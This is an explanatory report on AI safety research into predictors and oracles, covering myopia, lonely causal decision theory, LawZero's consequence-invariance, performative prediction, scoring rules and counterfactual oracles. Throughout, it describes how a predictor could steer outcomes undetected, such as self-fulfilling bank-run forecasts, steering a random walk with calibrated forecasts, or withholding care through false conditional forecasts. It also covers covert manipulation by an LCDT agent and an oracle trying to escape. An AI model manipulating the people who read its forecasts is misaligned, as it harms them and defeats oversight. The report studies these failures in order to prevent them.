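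It can be hard to tell whether a design has removed an incentive. Earlier researchers had proposed training a recommendation system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that training would not reward it for changing the user's opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit the user model to past clicks, the model will reflect how people's opinions shift after they see recommendations. The recommender then adapts to those shifts, which makes its influence on people goal-directed.

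The result also depends on how much of a system's history the analysis includes. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a network with frozen weights usually isn't an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues think that anyone looking for goal-directed behavior should often include the creation process. The result depends on the choice of variables too. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's goal as being in the right-hand square.

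*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* builds on this definition by making it a matter of degree. One of its scales ranks how a system models outcomes, from simple correlations, through the effects of interventions, to what would have happened if the past had been different. The paper puts present language models at the bottom. LawZero's Predictor must answer questions about interventions, so it would rank higher, even though nobody would have given it a goal.

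### Ignoring later results

Myopia limits how far ahead results count. An agent that plans over time can be described as maximizing a weighted sum,

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …,

where r_0 is the immediate reward, r_1 is the next one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has about a third of its full weight. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, an essay he wrote with a co-author, calls an agent of this kind "time-limited myopic". If the agent's task is to imitate a person, it will never imitate badly now in order to make later imitation easier.

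The definition for predictors is similar. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a myopic predictor makes each output the best prediction it can, and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier. Suppose a system forecasts a bank's withdrawals every day for 30 days. A wildly exaggerated forecast on the first day could start a run and close the bank, which would make the other 29 forecasts trivial because withdrawals would be zero. A predictor scored on all 30 days could gain by doing this, but a myopic one couldn't, because it chooses the first forecast only for that day's accuracy, which the exaggeration would reduce.

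But myopia doesn't remove the effect of a forecast on its own outcome. The earlier 99 percent forecasts, which caused the bank failures they predicted, would each have scored well on their own question. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, two researchers who sign as Rubi and Johannes discuss "episodic" myopia, in which each prediction is a separate episode and the predictor considers only how that prediction turns out. An episode can still be long, since a forecast about the year 2050 would have more than twenty years to influence its outcome. Rubi and Johannes think myopia is probably necessary for safety and may be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous the remaining incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts is.

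### Ignoring the audience

Another approach is to make the system disregard its influence on other people. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, also from the Alignment Forum, aims to rule out deception without reducing a system's other abilities. Deceiving someone means changing what they believe or do, so a system that assumes it can't affect anyone's decisions has no reason to deceive them.

Ordinary causal decision theory says to pick the action whose effects are best. An agent using "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT) does the same, but first edits its model of the world. Wherever a chain of causes runs from its own choice to another agent's decision, or to one of its own future decisions, it cuts the last link. It replaces that link with a fixed prior over what it was likely to do, so those decisions in its model respond to that expectation instead of to its actual choice.

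To put numbers on this, suppose depositors start a run with probability 90 percent if the announced risk is above 50 percent, and with probability 5 percent otherwise. Suppose also that the system's fixed prior gives a 10 percent chance that it will announce a number above 50. It then puts the chance of a run at

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135,

and it uses this 13.5 percent whichever announcement it is considering. It can't start a run to win a bet, or prevent one to protect the town's savings, because in its edited model no announcement makes a run more or less likely.

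The edit requires a decision about what counts as an agent. If some depositors use a simple program that withdraws their money whenever the forecast passes 50 percent, the model might treat the program as a mechanism and leave the link between forecast and withdrawals in place. The system could then plan to trigger the program. This is the thermostat problem again, and here the system's safety depends on whether the program counts as an agent.

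An LCDT system can also manipulate people without changing their decisions. Suppose it expects someone to press the left of two buttons. In its model it can't affect which button they press, but it can swap the wires so that the left button does what the right one used to do. It would have no reason to hide the swap, which might make the swap easier to catch. LCDT can also remove effects that the system needs to consider. If a person supplies the system's reward directly, no action seems to affect the reward, and the system has no basis for choosing between actions. How far ahead the system plans depends on its prior over its own later decisions. It has no use for the first step of a long plan if the prior is that it will do nothing afterwards, but it may take that step if the prior is that it will carry on much as before.

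Rubi and Johannes apply the same idea to oracles, systems that only answer questions. They call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores any relation between its prediction and the world it is predicting. It treats the world as fixed, with only one right answer. They consider consequence-blindness equivalent to following LCDT, because a prediction can affect the world only through agents who hear it. The withdrawal program seems to be an exception, unless it counts as an agent.

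A system can answer questions about an imaginary world without being consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare an oracle to somebody who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, and who may choose an answer that impresses their friends. An oracle could likewise predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction, and still choose its words for their effect on the people who do read it.

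The cost of blindness is accuracy. Suppose the bank fails with probability 90 percent if there is a run and 13 percent if there isn't. A blind oracle that uses the 13.5 percent figure calculates

0.135 × 0.9 + 0.865 × 0.13 ≈ 0.23

and announces 23 percent. But after an announcement that low, the chance of a run is only 5 percent, and the real risk of failure is about 17 percent. A forecaster that allowed for its own influence could say 17 and be right. (It could also say 82 and be right, which is the trouble with letting a forecaster allow for its own influence.)

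It is also unclear how to train an oracle to be blind. The oracle's answers had no effect on the events in a historical dataset, so an oracle that ignores its effects and one that exploits them can fit the data equally well. Rubi and Johannes conclude that full blindness would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody currently knows how to make it more likely through training.

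### Shuffling the future

LawZero describes consequence-invariance informally as giving the predictor no incentive to influence what happens next. Bengio and colleagues define it formally as a symmetry. The predictor may have full information about its own effects, but it must treat two futures alike unless the past or the prior gives a reason to distinguish them.

A tiny example world has one past fact, whether a bank filed its accounts late, and one future event, a fair coin toss.

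| Past | Future | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Filed late | Heads | 5% |
| Filed late | Tails | 5% |
| Filed on time | Heads | 45% |
| Filed on time | Tails | 45% |

A consequence shuffle rearranges these possible worlds without changing the past or the prior probability of any event. Swapping heads and tails is permitted, but swapping "late" and "on time" isn't, because it changes the past. If the coin landed heads 70 percent of the time, swapping heads and tails wouldn't be permitted either, because it would exchange a more probable future for a less probable one.

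In symbols, let Ω be the set of possible worlds and P_0 the prior. The permitted shuffles are

C = {invertible σ: Ω → Ω such that P_0(σE) = P_0(E) for every event E, and σ(ω) agrees with ω about the past, for every world ω}.

C is a mathematical *group*, so undoing a permitted shuffle or performing two in a row is also a permitted shuffle. As in the training objective, the dataset, its causes and the causal laws count as past, and the answers the system releases count as future.

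A shuffle also translates questions. Under the coin swap, "Will it land heads, given that the bank filed late?" becomes "Will it land tails, given that the bank filed late?" If Q is a predictor, then σQ is the predictor that answers each question the way Q answers the translated one. The definition has three parts:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ for every shuffle in C. In other words, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) whenever both questions are ones the system accepts.
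- A training objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), so that it gives a predictor and its shuffled version the same loss.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}), where ν gives the probability that a training step turns one predictor into another.

A predictor that gives heads 60 percent and tails 40 percent violates the condition for predictors. The objective may penalize that error, but it must apply the same penalty to a predictor that gives heads 40 percent and tails 60 percent. If the next training step has a 30 percent chance of moving the first predictor to 55 and 45, it must have the same chance of moving the second to 45 and 55.

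### Why the posterior passes

The training target, P_n, is consequence-invariant. The proof takes a few lines, with D_n standing for the dataset and ∧ for "and":

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy | σx, D_n)

= P_0(σy | σx, σD_n)

= P_0(σy ∧ σx ∧ σD_n) / P_0(σx ∧ σD_n)

= P_0(y ∧ x ∧ D_n) / P_0(x ∧ D_n)

= P_n(y | x).

The first line is the definition of the posterior. The second holds because the data belong to the past, which the shuffle doesn't change. The third is the conditional probability written as a ratio. The fourth holds because a shuffle doesn't change the prior probability of any event, and the remaining ratio is again the posterior. So if neither the prior nor the data favor one of two futures over the other, the posterior won't either.

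Most real questions lack the obvious symmetry of a fair coin. The bank, for example, has a 17 percent risk of failure. The definition still applies because, in the paper's model of the world, all remaining uncertainty comes from hidden random bits, and every setting of those bits is equally likely. Suppose there are 100 settings and the bank fails in 17 of them. A permitted shuffle can exchange those 17 with another 17 in which the bank survives. An invariant predictor must then give "the bank fails" the same probability as "one of these other 17 settings occurs".

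Because of the random bits, the group is guaranteed to contain many shuffles. A shuffle can permute future noise, flip any chosen set of future coins, or exchange two self-consistent forecasts that had the same prior probability. But the 17 surviving settings may have nothing in common that anyone could describe, and the condition applies only if the system accepts both the original question and its translation. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many of these counterpart events people can express in questions of limited length. They call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it.

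### A walk that follows its forecast

The paper's main example is a case in which accuracy offers no protection at all. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right along the whole numbers at each turn. Before each move, the system announces a probability *q* that the marker will go right. The world then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the marker goes right if that number is below *q*. Announcements under 1/4 work like 1/4, and announcements over 3/4 work like 3/4. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its claim that the forecasts come true requires this version.)

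Every announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore makes itself correct. Suppose a predictor tries to bring the marker to +5. It announces 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. On average, the marker moves half a step per turn toward +5 and first reaches it after ten turns. All the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so no accuracy test would reveal that the predictor was steering.

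Consequence-invariance does rule this predictor out, in five steps:

1. Reflect the future in a mirror at 0. Every random number *r* becomes 1 − *r*, every position *z* after the start becomes −*z*, and an announcement of *q* at *z* becomes an announcement of 1 − *q* at −*z*. Every step to the right is now a step to the left.
2. Check that the shuffle is permitted. The starting point is still 0, so the past is unchanged. The numbers *r* and 1 − *r* are equally likely, and the example assumes a prior in which all announcements are equally likely too.
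3. Apply the condition for predictors. It gives Q(right | *z*) = Q(left | −*z*).
4. Left and right are the only options, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Therefore Q(right | *z*) = 1 − Q(right | −*z*).
5. Let b(*z*) = Q(right | *z*) − 1/2, which measures how far the forecast leans to the right. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the previous equation gives b(*z*) = −b(−*z*), or b(−*z*) = −b(*z*).

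Mathematicians call a function with this property *odd*. Any lean at 2 requires an equal and opposite lean at −2, and there can be no lean at 0. The table applies the condition to four predictors.

| Predictor | b(−2) | b(0) | b(2) | Odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to +5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | No |
| Steers to 0 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Steers to +5 from the right of 0 and to −5 from the left | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | Yes |
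| Always announces 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The same argument rules out steering to any fixed target other than 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that steering to 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The mirror has to stand at 0 because the marker starts there and the shuffle can't change the past. If the marker had started at 12, the mirror would stand at 12, and a predictor that steered to 12 would pass. So in this example the mirror allows a predictor that keeps the world in its starting state. This exception matters because preserving the status quo is a goal like any other, and many people would object to a forecaster that pursued it.

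The predictor in the third row also shows that the mirror provides only limited neutrality. This predictor doesn't favor +5 over −5, but it favors both over every other place. Excluding it would require more shuffles.

In a variant in the paper that has such a shuffle, the positions form a circle, and the world moves the marker to a random starting point after the system's release. Rotating the circle is then a permitted shuffle, so an invariant predictor must lean by the same amount at every position. It can push the marker clockwise all the way around, but it can't make the marker stop at a particular position. This protection is stronger because the random start leaves nothing to distinguish one position from another, but banks and governments don't usually have that kind of symmetry.

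### Where the definition gives little protection

Whether a predictor counts as consequence-invariant depends on the prior. In the random walk, the mirror was available only because all announcements were equally likely under the prior. If the prior had instead assigned probability 1 to the system announcing 3/4 to the left of +5 and 1/4 to the right, the posterior would predict a walk toward +5, and the predictor that matched it would steer the marker there. That predictor would also count as consequence-invariant, because the proof works for any prior. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that any definition that the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior. The safety case therefore has to address how neutral the prior is in practice.

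The definition does not constrain predictions of future events that the past already determines. The present orbits of the Earth and Moon determine the date of the next solar eclipse, for example, so no permitted shuffle changes it. A predictor could give that eclipse a probability of 2 percent without violating the symmetry, though the objective J would penalize the mistake.

Useless predictors can also be consequence-invariant. A program that answers 50 percent to every question gives the same answer to a question and its translation under any shuffle, so consequence-invariance isn't a definition of honesty.

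Finally, the property is hard to test from outside. To show that a predictor violates it, a tester has to find a permitted shuffle that moves the relevant event, then ask both versions of the question. This is easy for the random walk, whose rules fit in a paragraph. It is harder for the bank, because a failure also changes what happens to the depositors, the insurers, the newspapers and the bank's competitors. A shuffle that exchanges "fails" and "survives" has to change all of these to match, without making any event more or less probable. Failing to find a violation would prove little, since testers may not have thought of the right shuffle. Bengio and colleagues therefore offer the property as a design specification, not as a practical test of a finished system.

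### Why the requirement applies to training

The posterior is invariant, but Bengio and colleagues don't require the same of every predictor during training. A new network starts with random weights, so it might give heads 61 percent and tails 44, and a partly trained network will make uneven errors too. If the condition applied at every step, the untrained network would already violate it.

The paper requires indifference of the objective and the training process, rather than of each predictor. A half-trained predictor may lean toward +5 by accident, but training must treat it the same as the mirror-image predictor that leans toward −5. If the random starting weights also favor neither side, the two predictors are equally likely to appear at every later stage. If the starting weights favor one side, training may carry that imbalance forward, and the paper accounts for it separately.

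A training process could satisfy this requirement even if every predictor it produced steered toward some outcome, as long as those outcomes varied as much as the symmetries require. The symmetries restrict which outcomes training favors, but not how often it produces a predictor that favors one. Bengio and colleagues need a further argument to show that such predictors would be rare.

They believe it should be possible to build an objective that has the symmetry by construction. One ingredient is to train on a question and its translation equally often. If questions about heads appeared twice as often as questions about tails, training could correct errors about heads faster. They say that choosing training questions under such a requirement would satisfy the formal condition automatically. That is plausible for the objective, provided the loss for each question matches the loss for its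 translation. It is less obvious for the training process. Each step adjusts a network's weights, and a bias toward heads may be easier to unlearn than an equal bias toward tails because of the network's wiring or how often each word appears. They also say that the requirement is strong and that they may eventually want to relax it.

The relation between the formal condition and LawZero's informal training rule is unsettled as well. The informal rule bans any signal that rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The paper argues that an objective which breaks this rule in a typical way also breaks the symmetry. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but releasing Q_1 tends to bring about heads, releasing Q_2 tends to bring about tails, and the objective gives Q_1 a lower loss only because it prefers heads. Swap heads and tails. Now σQ_2 is the one that brings about heads,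 so J(σQ_2) < J(σQ_1). If the objective were consequence-invariant, the swap wouldn't change either predictor's loss, and we would have

J(Q_2) = J(σQ_2) < J(σQ_1) = J(Q_1) < J(Q_2),

which is impossible.

The argument works when the objective prefers one of two outcomes that a shuffle can exchange, but it is less convincing when the objective prefers a *kind* of outcome that looks the same after the exchange. Suppose developers of the random-walk predictor broke the informal rule by keeping whichever version had the most accurate forecasts after release. A version that always announces 1/2 would have an average logarithmic penalty of about 0.69. Versions that always announce 3/4 or always announce 1/4 would each get about 0.56, because they make the marker more predictable. Selecting versions this way would reward influencing the marker, but it would reward pushes to the left and right equally,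 so the mirror wouldn't reveal the problem.

Perhaps a subtler shuffle would. But this case worries Rubi and Johannes most, because life is chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be those in which everyone is dead. Until someone works out how the formal and informal requirements are related, it seems unwise to drop the informal one on the assumption that the formal one covers it, and Bengio and colleagues keep both.

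## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A *performative* prediction affects the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, while a forecast of an epidemic can lead people to take precautions that prevent it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, though Fornasiere and colleagues point out that sociologists had long written about self-fulfilling prophecies and economists about reflexivity. Rubi and Johannes give an example from online prediction markets where people could bet on whether someone would find a romantic partner. A high price makes the person look desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, so the price may affect whether anybody asks them out.

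An election forecast can help cause the result it predicts or help prevent it. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, a forecast is more likely to fulfill itself when no other signal, such as a poll, competes with it. It is more likely to defeat itself when the favorite's supporters think victory is certain and stay home.

The usual way to make a forecaster honest is to reward accuracy. That works well when forecasts have no effect on the outcome, but it can fail badly for performative forecasts, which influence what they predict.

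### Why a good score can require a bank run

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best score from announcing the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. Squared error is a common example. If the forecaster announces *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. If the real risk is *r*, the expected penalty is

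*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term on the right measures how far the announcement is from the truth, and honesty makes it zero. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. An ordinary forecaster can't change the second term, so it does best by being honest.

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.3 if the announced risk is below 0.5, and with probability 0.95 otherwise, because a high announced risk frightens depositors. The announcement now affects both terms.

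| Announced risk | Real risk | (*p* − *r*)² | *r*(1 − *r*) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

Both 0.3 and 0.95 are self-consistent: each is correct once the forecaster has announced it. But the penalty for 0.95 is less than a quarter of the penalty for 0.3, because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict. Rewarding a forecaster only for accuracy therefore favors forecasts that cause the run. Even announcing 0.6, which is wrong by 35 percentage points, gets a lower penalty than the honest forecast of 0.3, which does not set off a run.

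Unlike the strategic forecaster at the start of this report, this one has no stake in the bank at all.

### When the best forecast is false

In the bank example, the forecast with the best score is at least true, but that isn't always the case. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better.

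Suppose a bank's real risk of failure is 15 percent plus half the announced risk. The only self-consistent forecast is 30 percent, because announcing it makes the real risk 15 + 15 = 30 percent. The expected squared error of that forecast is 0.21. For an announced probability *p*, the expected squared error is 0.15 + 0.2*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0. The forecaster therefore minimizes expected error by announcing that the bank can't fail, when the real risk after that announcement is 15 percent.

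A lie of one percentage point shows why. Announcing 29 percent instead of 30 lowers the real risk to 29.5 percent. The inaccuracy worsens the score by 0.000025, but the outcome also becomes more predictable, which improves the score by about 0.002, or 81 times as much. Near an honest forecast, the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the lie, while the gain from predictability grows in proportion to the lie. Small lies therefore nearly always improve the score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the world's response to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest (leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1).

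They also put limits on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. With two outcomes and squared error, if each extra percentage point of forecast risk adds 0.2 points to the real risk, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most 10 points. Some cases reach that limit. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. This suggests that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples, though the simulations are too simple to tell us much about any real market.

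A better scoring rule can fix this for yes-or-no questions if we know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the world. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as we like, but these rules are hard to use. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can change the real probability by a full point, and we want errors below about 0.7 percentage points. Then the penalty for a small error near a probability of 2/3 has to be about 130,000 times the penalty for the same error near 1/2. A network trained this way might never learn to be accurate near 1/2. Any rule that achieves the same precision has a similar defect, and with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

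Even these special rules leave an incentive to prefer one honest forecast over another. With two outcomes, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is always the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank example, in which forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run are all self-consistent. Under ordinary squared error, the 60 percent forecast would never score best. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, although the real chance of a run after that announcement is about 95 percent.

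### Holding the world still

Developers can also keep the score the same and change how the system searches for a good forecast. They treat the world's response to the last forecast as fixed, find the best forecast for that world, and repeat. If the process settles on a forecast, that forecast is self-consistent. The process never rewards a forecast for making the world more predictable. LawZero's ban on sending training signals back through a deployed prediction has the same purpose.

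In the example with three self-consistent forecasts, if a forecaster starts by announcing a 50 percent chance of a run, the real chance becomes 47.6 percent. Announcing 47.6 lowers it a little further, and repeating this brings the forecast down to 10. A forecaster who starts at 70 percent moves up to 71.8 and eventually reaches 90. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this procedure safer than optimizing the score, because the outcome depends on the starting point and not on any goal. That seems right, but somebody has to pick the starting point, and starting at 70 still leads to a 90 percent chance of a run.

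### Forecasting each possible response

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the outcome depends on the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. A forecast above 70 percent therefore lowers the real risk to 20 percent, while a forecast of 70 percent or below leaves it at 90, so every forecast is wrong. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70 percent, which is as close to 90 as the predictor can get without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

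The sharp cutoff causes the trouble. When the response to a forecast is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast. Suppose the unit instead raised the chance of extra care steadily, from zero at a forecast of 60 percent to 100 percent at a forecast of 80 percent. Then a forecast of about 67 percent would be correct. But only a third of these patients would get the care, so a self-consistent forecast isn't necessarily a good basis for a decision.

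A more useful answer would give both numbers, 90 percent without the care and 20 percent with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the same idea to Covid-19. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 50 percent, and distancing always works, no single forecast can be right, but a pair of forecasts, one for each policy, can be. This requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the policy. In Hudson's example of a failure, a diner asks for a forecast about each restaurant without saying what they would order, so the forecast can still influence the choice of dish.

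Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to mislead, because only the forecast for the chosen action is ever tested. Outcomes are easier to predict for patients who don't get the extra care, with an expected squared error of 0.09 against 0.16 for those who do. A single predictor scored this way does best by truthfully giving 90 percent for no extra care and falsely giving more than 90 percent for extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody discovers that the second forecast was false. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule for a single predictor removes the incentive to mislead, unless the rule treats some outcomes or actions differently from others.

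Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each one on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Suppose one predictor falsely gives a 95 percent risk of death with extra care and the other gives the true 20 percent. The hospital counts only the most favorable forecast for each option, so it provides the care. The false forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.72 and the true one 0.16, so the first predictor scores 0.56 below its rival. A predictor would also gain nothing by steering the hospital toward predictable patients, because both predictors' accuracy would rise equally and the gains would cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

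Hudson proves that, in any equilibrium of this contest, the decision maker takes the best option. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. The main theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

His experiments relax that assumption a little, in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A network trained in the ordinary way, with a score that included its influence on the decision, became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took and less accurate about the rest. The decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also removed manipulative behavior a network had already learned. One version, in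 which two slightly different forecasts from the same network competed, did this faster than just removing the incentive to manipulate.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a more direct approach, the *counterfactual oracle*. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and is trying to escape. The system's reward is designed so that manipulating readers can't increase it.

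1. The oracle writes down its answer to a question.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen in those cases. It reports E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of the quantity *F* given the erasure *E*, and its answer has no effect on that value. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two linked copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

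Suppose the depositors in the first example stay calm if there is no announcement, and the bank then fails with probability 0.3. A counterfactual oracle does best by answering 0.3. An answer of 0.95 would have an expected penalty of about 0.63, because a hidden answer can't start a run. The answer of 0.3 is also correct when people read it.

That last step is partly luck, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment shows. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on the answers people read did not. (The self-consistent prediction for this company is 10.5,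 which the oracle has no reason to give.)

For some questions, this kind of inaccuracy is welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want the answers to be self-negating. A forecast of how many people a flood will kill if nobody hears the warning is useful because people will hear it and leave.

The design has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, collecting 10,000 scored answers takes about a million questions. The oracle is also only as good as the automatic checks. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a question about whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so no real answer has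 to stay hidden. The quality of the answers then depends on how well the system models that world.

People may also undermine the design unintentionally. When an oracle's answer is erased, they still want one, so they may ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes add that users are likely to rephrase the question and ask again.

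Several companies with counterfactual oracles could have the same problem even if nobody repeats a question. Suppose two companies each ask their own oracle about the bank. Each oracle predicts what will happen if its own answer is hidden but depositors see the other's. If the second oracle's answer is 0.95, there will be a run whatever the first oracle answers, so the first oracle's best answer is also 0.95. The same is true in reverse, so both oracles can settle on the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to prevent.

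Rubi and Johannes think avoiding this would require predictions about a world where nobody can build an oracle. No one knows how to train for that, since no training examples come from such a world. Forecasts about a world so different from ours would also often have little use.

### Asking about every possible announcement

LawZero wants forecasts about the real world that account for the forecasts' own effects, so it makes the announcement part of the question. The Predictor answers questions of the form "If the system announced *q*, how likely would the bank be to fail?" for many values of *q*. The scaffold then decides what to release, so the Predictor never chooses what to announce.

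Bengio and colleagues write such a question with the *do-operator*, a notation from the study of causality that separates setting a value from observing it. If we saw a careful forecaster announce 0.95, we would suspect that the bank's accounts were already in bad shape. The expression do(announce 0.95) means that something outside the model, such as a typing error, sets the announcement to 0.95. We learn nothing about the accounts from it, but it can still frighten the depositors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that adding a do-statement change only the Predictor's answers about the future, not its beliefs about the past.

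This removes the incentive in the bank example. The Predictor should answer 0.3 when asked about do(announce 0.3) and 0.95 when asked about do(announce 0.95). The posterior it is trained to match gives a single correct answer to each question. A false answer to the first question wouldn't reduce its loss, even if that answer led the scaffold to cause a run.

The scaffold then looks for an announcement that satisfies the consistency condition

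*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(announce *q*)),

where *y* is the event, *x* is the context and *Q* is the Predictor. The released number must be one that the Predictor would still give after taking the release into account. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted chance of a specified harm. In the bank example, this means announcing 0.3. If no number qualifies, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing one that comes as close as possible to satisfying the condition.

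The second rule works badly in the intensive care unit. An announcement of 70 percent differs from the real risk by 20 points, any higher announcement by more than 50, and any lower one by more than 20. So the scaffold would announce 70, as would a predictor optimizing its score, and the patients would go without the extra care. A check that compares releasing the forecast with withholding it might not help, since withholding it could also leave the patients without the care. The scaffold could do better by releasing the two conditional forecasts, which the Predictor should be able to supply. LawZero's rules seem to allow this, but the designers would have to notice that the hospital's cutoff makes it necessary.

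### Can the Predictor answer these questions?

The approach depends on accurate answers about announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this accuracy remains an open problem. The fixed training dataset contains no examples of how people react to this Predictor. Depositors' reactions to newspapers and credit ratings may be some guide, but people might trust a famous AI system much more or much less than a newspaper.

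Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the dataset. That could teach the Predictor what a do-statement means, but it is less clear that it would teach the Predictor how a whole country's depositors behave. Even the effects of existing forecasts are difficult to measure. *Price as Focal Point* notes that donors, journalists and campaign staff respond to market prices, polls and debates at once. Isolating the effect of the prices would take either natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the candidates' prospects shifts the prices, or statistical methods that researchers in the field haven't yet developed.

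Mistakes about how people react to a forecast can be hard to detect. Suppose the Predictor wrongly predicts that depositors will panic at any announcement above 0.25, when the real threshold is 0.5. It then predicts that announcing 0.3 would cause a run, so only 0.95 appears to satisfy the consistency condition. If the scaffold releases 0.95, there is a run, the bank fails 95 percent of the time, and the forecast looks accurate. Nobody learns that 0.3 would also have been correct, because nobody announced it. A guardrail that counts bank failures as harm should catch this case, provided the Predictor correctly predicts what happens when the system stays silent. It wouldn't catch a similar mistake about an outcome that its designers hadn't listed as harmful.

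### Choosing between two true forecasts

Even if the Predictor's answers are perfect, somebody has to choose between 0.3 and 0.95, and that choice determines whether there is a run. A scaffold that always picks the less harmful forecast is choosing an output for its effects, as an agent does. LawZero accepts this because the preference is written in readable code instead of hidden in a network's weights.

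That is a real advantage, but developers still wouldn't know what to write in the code. Almost everybody would rather the bank survived, but it is harder to say what a trusted system should do if forecasts of rising and falling share prices would both come true, since some people would gain from each. Rubi and Johannes observe that asking an oracle to pick the better forecast for humanity brings back the problem of specifying good goals, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

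Fornasiere and colleagues mention that a system could choose without looking at consequences by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. In the bank example, this gives 0.3, since 0.3 is closer to even odds than 0.95. But a sounder bank might fail with probability 0.02 if depositors are calm and 0.6 if they panic, with the same threshold of 0.5. The least committal forecast is then 0.6. Because the rule ignores consequences, it would start a run on a bank that would almost certainly have survived without one.

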